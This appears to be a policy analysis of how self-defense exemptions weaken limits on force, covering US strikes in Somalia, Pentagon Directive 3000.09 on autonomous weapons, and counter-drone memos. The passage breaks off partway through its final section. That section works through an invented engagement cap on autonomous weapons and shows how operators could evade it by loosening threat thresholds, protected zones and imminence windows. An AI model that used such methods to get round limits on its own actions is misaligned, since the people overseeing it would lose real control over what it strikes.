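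The limits tightened again under President Biden, but defensive strikes remained easy to order. In July 2021 the head of US Africa Command (AFRICOM), General Stephen Townsend, ordered a strike to protect the Danab, a US-trained Somali commando force, without first consulting the White House. No Americans were under threat. A Pentagon spokesperson cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which was probably unnecessary because the Somali government had consented to American operations. The president's own policy was the relevant limit.

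Biden's permanent policy, which followed in 2022, required the president to approve new targets and restored the requirement of near certainty about the target's identity. But Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means for the War* noted that it did not require advance approval for strikes in defense of American or designated partner forces. By then American officials had described almost all of AFRICOM's strikes under Biden as collective self-defense. The article argued that the policy would change little in Somalia, and that in at least some cases the self-defense label might have been a pretext for supporting Somali offensives.

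The exemption was probably deliberate, though, since the White House presumably knew how AFRICOM had been describing its strikes when it wrote the new policy. A president may want to decide personally which militant leaders to hunt but still let a general protect an ally under fire. Commanders who used the exemption to protect allies were following the policy, and would have evaded it only with strikes that did not really defend anyone.

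In early 2025 the second Trump administration rolled back Biden's limits and returned more decisions to commanders, and the number of strikes in Somalia rose sharply.

### How an offensive produces a defensive strike

Suppose AFRICOM wants al-Shabaab out of a town but would need Washington's approval to bomb the group's positions there. Somali soldiers, whom Americans have trained and advised, set out to take the town. They need no American permission for their own operation in their own country. An American drone follows overhead. When the soldiers get close, the militants shoot at them, which is a hostile act against a designated partner force. The drone may then fire at the same positions without Washington's approval.

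The claim of self-defense in this example is honest, since the soldiers are under fire and some might die without help. But the Somali advance brought about the fight and determined where and when it happened, so the limit on offensive strikes has little effect on what the drone bombs. The strike would look the same whether a planner intended this from the start or only wanted to help an ally and protect him on the way.

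New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* (2024) describes several strikes that fit this pattern. On 23 and 25 January 2023, American aircraft struck near Xaradheere, a town Somali forces said they had captured a week earlier. AFRICOM said that al-Shabaab had attacked Somali soldiers operating in the area, while Somali media described an offensive to clear the surrounding villages. On 10 February, a strike near the port of Hobyo killed twelve fighters who, according to a Somali general, were fighting government troops from trenches. Fighters in trenches are usually defending a position, though their fire can still endanger the troops advancing on it.

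The 19 July strike is harder to describe as self-defense. AFRICOM said it had supported Somali soldiers "who were engaged by the terrorist organization". Somali state news reported a "planned air and ground operation" against a gathering of militants. Both accounts could be partly true, because troops on a planned operation can come under fire. But if the air strike was part of the plan, someone had decided on it before any troops needed defending, much as at Kunduz. Somali state media also had reasons to present the event as a government success.

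Before dawn on 26 May, al-Shabaab overran a Ugandan-held base at Bulo Marer, killed at least 57 soldiers and took heavy weapons, including two tanks. Later that day an American aircraft destroyed captured equipment, apparently as the militants were withdrawing. AFRICOM's press release did not mention self-defense, but the command used the label when New America asked. The strike was sensible and closely connected to a real attack, but it did less to protect the base that had just fallen than other bases where the militants could have used the weapons.

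### What the strike counts can test

If commanders were relabeling offensive strikes to avoid the approval rules, they would have had less reason to do so when approval became easier. The share of strikes called self-defense should therefore have fallen after the rules were loosened in 2017 and 2025, and risen when Biden tightened them.

According to New America, the United States declared 19 operations in Somalia in 2023, and AFRICOM called 16 of them (84 percent) collective self-defense. The other three targeted leaders of al-Shabaab and of the Somali branch of the Islamic State.

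| Declared US operations in Somalia, 2023 | Number | People killed, by US estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Against militant leaders | 3 | 12 |
| Self-defense, after a major attack on a base | 2 | 30 |
| Self-defense, other | 14 | 76 |
| Total | 19 | 118 |

These numbers have some limitations. One of the 19 was a ground raid, which AFRICOM does not count as a strike. The estimate of 30 dead comes from a single battle and may include people killed by Somali soldiers, and AFRICOM did not release a death toll for one of its December strikes. The "other" category is New America's own and covers strikes that did not come just after a known major attack on a base, though the soldiers may still have been under fire.

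The breakdown between offensive and defensive strikes is missing for 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2025. Without it, the share of strikes labeled defensive can't be compared before and after each loosening of the rules, as the test requires. The 84 percent figure alone does not show that offensive strikes were relabeled, because when a rule makes offensive strikes rare, most of the remaining strikes will be defensive even if every commander labels them honestly.

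A fall in the defensive share of strikes would not prove much either. Suppose that commanders carry out 16 defensive and three offensive strikes in a year under tight rules, then add 40 offensive strikes when the rules are loosened. The defensive share drops from 84 percent to 27 percent, even though no strike has been relabeled. The number of defensive strikes would be more informative. If commanders had been labeling some offensive strikes as defensive, that number should fall once the rules let them call those strikes offensive, provided that the amount of fighting on the ground stays about the same.

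The limited evidence on this point goes against simple relabeling. Just Security reports that strikes in collective self-defense of partner forces increased under Trump after 2017, along with strikes in general. But Trump also sent more advisers, eventually about 700, and authorized more intensive support for Somali forces, which would have led to more battles in which partners needed help. Self-defense strikes would therefore have increased if they were labeled honestly, but the additional fighting could also have hidden a fall in relabeling.

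Comparing similar strikes under different rules is more suggestive. In March 2016, when the 2013 limits applied, the United States described the killing of about 150 fighters at an al-Shabaab training camp as self-defense. On 21 November 2017, after the limits were loosened, it struck another al-Shabaab camp and reported killing more than 100 militants. New America counts that strike among the more explicitly offensive ones of the Trump years. In October 2018 the United States killed about 60 near Xaradheere. Its press release did not mention defense and justified air strikes as a way to reduce the group's ability to plot attacks and disrupt its leadership. Relabeling would produce this pattern, but the legal status of al-Shabaab had also changed in between, and the fighters in the 2016 camp may really have been about to attack. Three strikes are too few to rule out these other explanations.

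### Africa Command's account

AFRICOM says its partners were under attack and needed help, and some of the 2023 strikes fit that explanation very well. On 20 January, more than 100 al-Shabaab fighters stormed a Somali army base at Galcad with car bombs. Seven soldiers died, including the base's deputy commander, a senior Danab officer. An American drone joined the battle while it was still going on. The base existed because Somali forces had captured Galcad in an offensive only a week before, but its garrison was clearly defending itself.

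Brigadier General Rose Keravuori, AFRICOM's deputy director of intelligence, has defended the distinction between these strikes and offensive ones. She said that helping forces under attack was absolutely necessary, but that "the jury is out" on how effective offensive air strikes would be, and she warned that they could harm Somali civilians. She also said that the defensive strikes were meant to show partners "we are here to support their operations". This describes air support fairly openly and does not suggest that the command was hiding the connection between the strikes and those operations.

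The death tolls partly support her. Apart from the battle at Galcad, no self-defense strike in 2023 killed more than 13 people by the American estimate, far fewer than the large strikes of 2017 and 2018. New America concludes that defensive strikes, even those that assist an offensive, differ meaningfully from a policy of attacking al-Shabaab wherever it gathers. Having to wait until partners were in a fight apparently did limit what AFRICOM bombed, even though the exemption was wide and commanders relied on it heavily.

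Whether the self-defense label is accurate for most of the 14 strikes in the "other" category depends on a few facts, such as who fired first, whether the soldiers could have withdrawn, and whether anyone had planned the air strike before the shooting started. Investigators could establish facts like these at Kunduz because they had the gunship's recordings and the convoy's tracking data. They investigated because the gunship had destroyed a hospital. In Somalia, the public usually gets a press release with a location, an estimate of the dead and the self-defense label.

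## Defensive categories in current rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, but certain weapons intended for defense can skip this review. This exemption covers whole types of weapon and applies before they enter service, whereas officers at Kunduz and in Somalia applied the self-defense exemption to one strike at a time.

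### What the review is for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that the design accounts for risks to non-targets.

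The American military already had autonomous weapons when it wrote the first version of its policy on them. Soon after the 2023 revision, the defense news site Breaking Defense explained that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defense systems often have a fully automatic mode. Operators use it to let the computer choose targets and fire during saturation attacks, when more weapons arrive than they can handle one by one.

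The need for speed in battle is a good reason to let these defensive weapons fire without human approval, but a weak reason to exempt them from a review that takes place long before any battle. The better argument for the exemption is that the weapons were familiar and had a narrow purpose, so three senior officials would have learned little by examining each new model.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts

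The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted lethal autonomous weapons only for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A human had to supervise the weapon, and it could not select humans as targets. It could protect only a manned installation or the manned platform that carried it, such as a ship.

These are the easiest cases of self-defense, such as shooting down a missile on its way to a ship, but errors still happen. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter.

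The 2023 revision kept this exemption, widened it, and added another one for uncrewed vehicles.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | By a human | By an operator who can intervene and stop an engagement |
| Targets | Anything except humans selected as targets | Materiel |
| Installations | Static defense, if manned | Static defense, if people are there; the weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
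| Ships, vehicles and other platforms with people aboard | Onboard defense | Onboard or networked defense |
| Kind of attack, for both of these | Time-critical or saturation | Time-critical or saturation |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No defensive exemption | Exempt if the weapon defends ones deployed on operations, whatever the kind of attack |

The change in the wording on targets is smaller than it looks, because materiel means military equipment, which often has people inside. On a plain reading, both texts allow an exempt weapon to fire at a crewed aircraft or boat and kill everyone aboard, as long as it selects the craft and not the people as its target.

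Networked defense is a larger change because a launcher no longer has to be at the base or on the ship it protects. The Pentagon wants to spread out its defenses and link them by network so that an enemy can't destroy the radar, launcher and crew together, and the old wording did not clearly cover that arrangement. However, the 2023 text still calls this "local defense" without setting a distance, and it doesn't define "local defense," "time-critical" or "saturation."

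The directive has no specific rule for a lost connection, so Breaking Defense read too much into it when it also concluded that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and no supervisor is present. Allowing this could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, or take lives if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The directive requires a design that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's intended time and area must break off or ask for more input. One could argue that a weapon out of contact with its operator no longer meets the first requirement, or that it still does because the requirement concerns the weapon's design and not whether the link is working that day.

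The 2012 text had a rule for lost connections, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and lost contact, it was not to select new targets by itself. The 2023 text drops that sentence and instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously. This prevents the same problem for weapons that stay semi-autonomous, but not for a supervised autonomous weapon on a robot, which now has its own exemption.

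### Robots that defend themselves

The new exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". Unlike the older exemption, it does not require the defense to be local or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, and it has no word like "intercept" that would limit the weapon to stopping an attack already on its way.

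Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed ground robot. He gave the example of Spot, a robot dog, carrying supplies. Because an enemy might attack it, the army could, without senior approval, give it an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If Spot then wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them, as long as it didn't target humans. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he said. A drone in enemy territory is always in danger, so almost any weapon on it could count as defensive.

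Kallenborn is right about the review. Modified weapons can also avoid it, because adding an autonomous mode to a robot already in service normally requires the review unless the intended use is exempt. A self-defense gun for an existing supply robot could therefore go ahead under ordinary procurement rules. His example goes too far only if it is read to mean that the robot would be allowed to attack the tanks, which the directive does not authorize and the rules of engagement might well prohibit.

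There is a practical case for the new exemption. An uncrewed boat that patrols alone for weeks is easy to sink or steal, and it loses much of its value if it can't protect itself. A gun that shoots down small drones diving at the boat is not the kind of weapon that worries most people. But the 2012 exemption protected people on a ship or a base, who might die if the weapon had to wait. The 2023 addition protects equipment with nobody aboard, and the target may be a vehicle with a crew. It would have made more sense to limit the addition to a narrower range of attacks than the 2012 exemption, or at least to the same range.

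The wording also makes it hard to tell a defensive robot from an offensive one. A robot built to hunt tanks and a supply robot built to survive an encounter with them could carry the same gun, sensors and software. They would differ in what their makers say the gun is for and where commanders send them. A commander who sends the supply robot toward tanks can expect it to need defending, just as Somali soldiers advancing on a town could expect to come under fire.

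### What the exemption removes and what it leaves in place

An exempt weapon does not need approval from the three senior officials before development or fielding. The rest of the directive still applies. The weapon must go through realistic testing and a legal review, its operators must be trained, and anyone who uses it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

However, the exemption also removes a check on the weapon's design. The requirement that the design account for risks to non-targets appears only on the list of things the senior officials check, so they don't check it for exempt weapons. Other parts of the directive cover similar ground, since they require all autonomous weapons to minimize unintended engagements.

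Directive 3000.09 does not limit the number of engagements for any weapon, exempt or not. The closest it comes is a requirement about time and area, which holds a system to whatever limits the commander intends. A commander who wanted a system to shoot down two hundred drones in an hour would not exceed any limit on engagements. The directive's exemption therefore differs from an exemption to an engagement cap, which would free a weapon from a limit while it was firing.

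At Kunduz, a commander called a planned bombardment self-defense on the night of the attack. Relabeling under the directive would happen earlier, when someone described a general-purpose weapon as defensive in its development papers, perhaps years before it was first fired. That person might believe the description, since engineers often start with a narrow purpose and commanders later find a wider one.

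The 2023 text has two safeguards against this. First, procurement guidance must require officials to document their finding that a weapon falls within an exemption, once before development and again before fielding. Second, after the weapon enters use, the commanders in charge of American operations need specific approval to use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exemptions. This rule would apply to a commander who sent Kallenborn's robot out to hunt tanks, provided everyone agreed that hunting tanks was not "defending" the robot.

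Under both safeguards, insiders make the first decision. The armed services submit weapons for the senior review, so in practice they are the first to judge which weapons need it. In 2023 the Department of Defense set up a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but it does so at the request of a service or agency. The directive does not require anyone to publish the findings.

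The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 text omits that statement, but the waiver covers only the senior review and its criteria, and a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

A weapon that skips the senior review relies more heavily on the remaining checks, and their value depends on the people who carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible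 AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The survey also did not cover the defensive exemption.

### Whether anyone has misused it

There seems to be no publicly known case of misuse. Kallenborn's robot dog was a hypothetical example, and the other experts who spoke to Breaking Defense described what the new wording allows, not anything the Pentagon had done with it.

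Any such case would be hard to find. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The site suggested that either no program had the features that trigger the review or those that did had received waivers. The first explanation covers both programs that were far from meeting the criteria for review and programs that didn't need review because they fit an exemption. By January 2023 the Pentagon was disclosing less. When a campaign group asked about past reviews, the Pentagon replied that it could not comment on specific weapons.

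Officials who wanted to avoid the review might not need the defensive exemption, because semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. These are allowed to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses a case in which the formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected the targets. The article also describes weapons that could work autonomously but that armies run with an operator approving each target. Changing a setting or a standing order can be enough to move such a weapon from one category to another.

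As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. Whiplash, a project in development, involves autonomous armed jet skis. Under the 2023 exemption, it could matter whether their weapons would count as defending the vessel, but nobody has reported that the program relies on the exemption.

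### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a new review every year. No updated text seems to have become public, so the 2023 version remains the latest available.

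A new version could exist without the public knowing. In April the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the change became public only when Bloomberg News reviewed the document in June. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg story, the doctrine describes as future developments "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and the possible adoption of fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis unless those modes don't count as AI. They may not, since software can follow fixed rules without machine learning.

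The memorandum doesn't mention the defensive exemptions. It tells the agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which the Pentagon could do by widening the exemptions or dropping the review altogether. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and to respect the chain of command, which would support keeping the review. The privacy group EPIC mainly saw the push to remove barriers, as the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) shows. The Just Security article treated the order as a chance to tighten the definitions, and suggested starting with how narrow a "specific target group" has to be.

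### The Senate's defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the defensive exemptions also became law, they would be harder to narrow or otherwise change, because Congress would have to vote on changes that a secretary of defense can now make by rewriting the directive.

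The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but its draft would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention and to keep records of their target selection data and logic. Such records could help expose a false claim of defense, as the gunship's recordings did at Kunduz. A robot's log might show that the tank it destroyed was driving away. The log would be less useful if a commander had sent the robot down a road to provoke an attack and justify firing back, because it could show that the tank had fired first but not why the robot was sent there.

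The draft also calls for a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository should record cases where a weapon mistakes a truck for a missile launcher. It could easily miss offensive attacks deliberately labeled as self-defense, because a weapon that attacks its commander's intended target has not failed.

The draft assigns much of the checking of these systems to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill is not yet law. In October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that one related provision, for a robotic and autonomous systems command, was only in the Senate's version and might not make the final act. Without waiting for that provision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations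 on 30 September for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027.

### The counter-drone memos

The pressure to approve weapons quickly is greatest for defense against drones. Unauthorized drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A base commander who has to wait months for permission to use a jammer has a fair complaint. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up these approvals.

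ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the memo's main changes (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals so that troops can use a system before the paperwork is complete. If an official has not acted on a request after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

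Officials must also count delay as a risk, and anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which runs the Pentagon's counter-drone effort. A second version of the guidance, dated 5 November, requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". In it, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections were mostly about staff. They removed references to a deputy general counsel and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

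The memo's measures are a sensible response to a slow bureaucracy, and waiting is risky when drones are overhead. But they make refusing more troublesome than approving, which gives a doubtful official a reason to say yes. They also speed up the legal and safety reviews, which matter more for weapons that are exempt from the senior review. A supervised gun that defends a base against a swarm can be exempt as local defense. Jammers that act without an operator can be exempt under a separate clause of Directive 3000.09 on non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

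The memos don't loosen the rules on firing. The Pentagon's release on the September version, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says existing policies on operational use are unchanged, including procedures under the federal law on countering drones at certain military sites in the United States. Most counter-drone equipment also isn't autonomous as the directive defines the term. The memos show how a defensive purpose can shorten a weapon's approval, but they are not evidence that anyone has called an offensive weapon defensive to get it approved.

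### The Geneva text

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had been working since 2023 on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It worked by consensus, so any member could block the result.

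The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At a later meeting, the diplomat who introduced the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the group had reached consensus on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. This means states agreed on what an instrument might contain but not on whether it should be a binding treaty. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as agreement on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

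The text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. Limits on targets, on the duration and area of an operation or on the number of engagements would matter a great deal for relabeling, as would a separate rule for defensive systems, but the announcements are not evidence that the text includes any of these.

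The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft dated 18 December, characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition covers any system with those capabilities, regardless of its purpose, so a ship's missile defense in automatic mode could meet it as easily as an attack drone. Under a caveat in the draft, no part had consensus until the whole text did, so the final wording may differ.

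If a definition of autonomous weapons includes defensive ones, governments that own them can protect them from strict limits in two ways. They can ask for an exemption for defensive weapons, or they can keep the limits loose enough that they don't need one. Turkey's statement before the group adopted its report is closer to the second. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgment set no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law, and that they should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also held that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. On that reading, a navy could keep its missile defenses in automatic mode without having to call them defensive. It could do the same with an offensive weapon, and it would have no reason to relabel that weapon because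 there would be no new restriction to escape.

Other governments want firmer rules. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate from the group's text. The talks now have a new two-year mandate, dated 21 November 2026. If those states win limits on how an autonomous weapon may fire, countries that rely on automatic missile defense will have good reason to ask for an exemption. Negotiators will then have to decide whether the exemption covers only intercepting an attack or also "defending" a robot.

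## How operators could use a self-defense exemption in an engagement cap

Directive 3000.09 sets no engagement cap, and there seems to be no public record of a military that uses one, so this example is invented. Suppose a formation of missile launchers and armed drones protects a supply depot near a front line. Its weapons may carry out 20 autonomous engagements an hour, and after the twentieth they must hold fire until an officer at a higher headquarters approves more. Engagements that defend a protected asset do not count toward the 20, and the depot is on the list of protected assets.

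### Why the cap would have an exemption

An enemy sends 60 drones at the depot, one every ten seconds. Even if every shot hits, the formation reaches its cap after three minutes and twenty seconds, with 40 drones still to come. The officer at headquarters could approve more engagements, but would have to understand the situation and answer within seconds, over a link the enemy may be jamming.

Raising the cap to 60 would not solve the problem. An enemy who learned the new limit could send 80 drones, and on a day without a raid the formation could carry out 60 attacks an hour. No single cap can allow enough defensive fire while still restricting attacks, so the two need separate rules.

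Navies already work this way with the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range. Like Aegis and Patriot, it has an automatic mode for saturation attacks. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that people still exercise judgment, because a commander authorizes the gun's use and an operator turns on the automatic mode. He adds that the US Navy has used the system safely for decades, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

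The Phalanx would be hard to use for an offensive, since it can only hit what comes near the ship. The hypothetical formation's weapons reach much farther, so its software has to determine which engagements are defensive. Every hour it follows 1,000 objects, called tracks, and scores each one on how much it looks like an attacker. An engagement counts as defense if the track scores above a threshold, is within a set zone around a protected asset, and could strike that asset within a set time. The calculations below change one of these three settings at a time and assume that the other two conditions are met.

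### Lowering the threat threshold

Of the 1,000 tracks in an hour, 50 are attacking the depot. The other 950 are civilian trucks and aircraft, friendly drones, and enemy vehicles and drones doing something else. At a strict threshold, the software detects 98 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other tracks. At a loose threshold, it detects 99.8 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other tracks.

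| Average result in one hour | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers engaged, out of 50 | 49 | 49.9 |
| Attackers missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Non-attackers engaged, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
| Total exempt engagements | 68 | about 145 |
| Share of engagements on non-attackers | 28% | 66% |

Every ten hours, the loose threshold stops about nine more attackers but adds about 760 engagements of non-attackers, or about 84 for each additional attacker stopped. A commander might accept that if one missed drone could blow up an ammunition store and most of the non-attackers were cheap enemy drones, but it would be appalling if many of them were civilian aircraft.

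None of these engagements count toward the cap, because the exemption depends on how the software classifies a track. At the loose threshold, the formation fires on 95 non-attackers an hour, almost five times the cap, and still has all 20 of its capped engagements left. The proportion of mistakes is highest when there are fewest attackers. In an hour with 1,000 tracks and no attackers, the strict threshold produces 20 exempt engagements and the loose one produces 100, all of them mistakes.

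Real air defenses have had this problem even with far lower error rates. During 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably all successfully. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for each missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The batteries had no general air-defense role, but they could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. In one incident, the system had classified a friendly aircraft as such a missile.

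At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, Patriot would have wrongly flagged 820 of those flights, so it was much more accurate than the invented software. Even so, it fired on friendly aircraft once for every four or five missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board partly blamed a largely automatic operating mode designed for heavy missile attacks, and training that taught crews to trust the software. These were honest errors, but they show that a low error rate can still produce a high share of wrong engagements when attackers are rare.

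An operator who lowered the threshold in order to attack could truthfully report that the software had classified all 145 tracks as threats. He would be lying only if he claimed to have changed the setting to protect the depot. But he could not choose which non-attackers the weapons hit, and some might be civilians or on his own side. The tactic would therefore be most useful where nearly everything that moves belongs to the enemy.

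In such a place, the Pentagon's definition of an "unintended engagement" might not cover the errors either. The term refers to force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and a commander may be content to hit an enemy truck whatever it was doing.

The contractor that builds the scoring software would probably set the default threshold, and military programmers might adjust it. The commander may only see a choice between "normal" and "high alert", and never learn that "high alert" has five times as many false alarms. A contractor also has a reason to advertise the 99.8 percent and say little about the 10 percent. Just Security warns that defense contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even if this leaves the military less sure how a weapon works.

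### Widening the protected zone

The zone around the depot has a radius of 5 kilometers and covers about 79 square kilometers. Tripling the radius to 15 kilometers multiplies the area by nine, to about 707 square kilometers. If there is one enemy vehicle per ten square kilometers, the number inside the zone rises from about 8 to about 71.

A zone around a moving asset covers even more ground. If the commander adds a supply convoy to the list of protected assets and it drives 30 kilometers in a straight line in an hour, a 15-kilometer zone around it covers about 1,600 square kilometers. The commander also decides which ground the zone covers by choosing the convoy's route.

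The commander might have a good reason to widen the zone. Artillery can hit the depot from more than 15 kilometers away, so with a 5-kilometer zone, the formation would have to use one of its capped engagements to stop guns firing from that distance. The right size for the zone depends on the enemy's weapons, and the commander on the spot often knows the most about those.

The Pentagon widened the zones it defends for reasons like these on 8 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on stopping drones over bases in the United States. The Pentagon's *Fact Sheet* says that commanders may now defend a base beyond its "fence line", and that the guidance covers mobile assets as well as fixed ones. It also says the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", to give commanders more flexibility. The service secretaries may designate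 which facilities get special protection, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026).

The guidance also widened what counts as a threat to include unauthorized surveillance. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said in a Department of War release that unauthorized flights are a surveillance threat "even before they breach an installation perimeter". That is reasonable, since a drone with a good camera can film a base from outside the fence. The military also had a real problem to fix. Task & Purpose describes a report that found that some bases could not respond to drones or had limited ways to do so, and that some leaders were unsure which sites the rules covered.

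In the guidance, a military openly leaves the size of a defended zone and the standard for firing largely to the commander who will use them. The guidance does not concern engagement caps, and much of the equipment it covers is not autonomous. But if the invented cap used a zone set in the same way, the commander subject to the cap would also decide how much the cap covered.

A commander can widen the zone without saying anything false about the enemy, because the vehicles are within 15 kilometers of the depot. One who wanted more targets could still give a false reason for the new radius, and headquarters would find it hard to disprove, because the enemy almost always has some weapon that can reach the depot from that distance.

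### Lengthening the time in which a threat counts as imminent

Suppose the formation's software treats a threat as imminent if it could strike the depot within 30 seconds. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers 1.5 kilometers in that time, so an approaching drone counts as an imminent threat once it is 1.5 kilometers away. If someone changes the setting to five minutes, the distance becomes 15 kilometers, and the area in which a drone at that speed counts as a threat becomes a hundred times larger.

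Predictions are also less accurate over a longer time. A drone 1.5 kilometers from the depot and flying straight at it is very probably attacking. At 15 kilometers, it could still turn around or be headed for many other places. The software would therefore raise more false alarms when predicting attacks five minutes ahead than 30 seconds ahead, even with the same threshold.

The setting can also change which kinds of target count as imminent threats. A parked missile launcher's crew might need ten minutes to get it ready, and its missile might need another two to reach the depot. With a five-minute setting, the launcher is an ordinary military target, and attacking it uses up one of the 20 engagements. With a fifteen-minute setting, it counts as an imminent threat, even if its crew is asleep. With a one-day setting, a truck taking missiles to the launcher would probably qualify too.

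The operator can again tell the truth, because the launcher could hit the depot within fifteen minutes. But the word "imminent" in the formation's records is misleading. A reader at headquarters would probably imagine a missile about to launch, while the software applied the word to anything that could strike within the chosen time. Governments made the same shift in the dispute over Iran, from what an enemy is about to do to what it could do, but here it happens through a software setting.

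Human commanders can interpret the vague definition of "imminent" in the American standing rules of engagement case by case. Software needs a number, so a programmer or a contractor's engineer has to pick one, with or without a military lawyer's advice. Commanders may later leave that default alone because they assume someone considered it carefully. The number matters more as people have less time to question it, and NDTV reported that the Pentagon, in its revised targeting doctrine, expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing.

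### Sending armed drones forward to draw fire

The last method does not change the threshold, the zone or the time. The enemy has 36 air-defense batteries spread along a valley. If the formation attacked them directly, it would reach its cap after 20 and would have to wait for the next hour, or for headquarters, before attacking the other 16.

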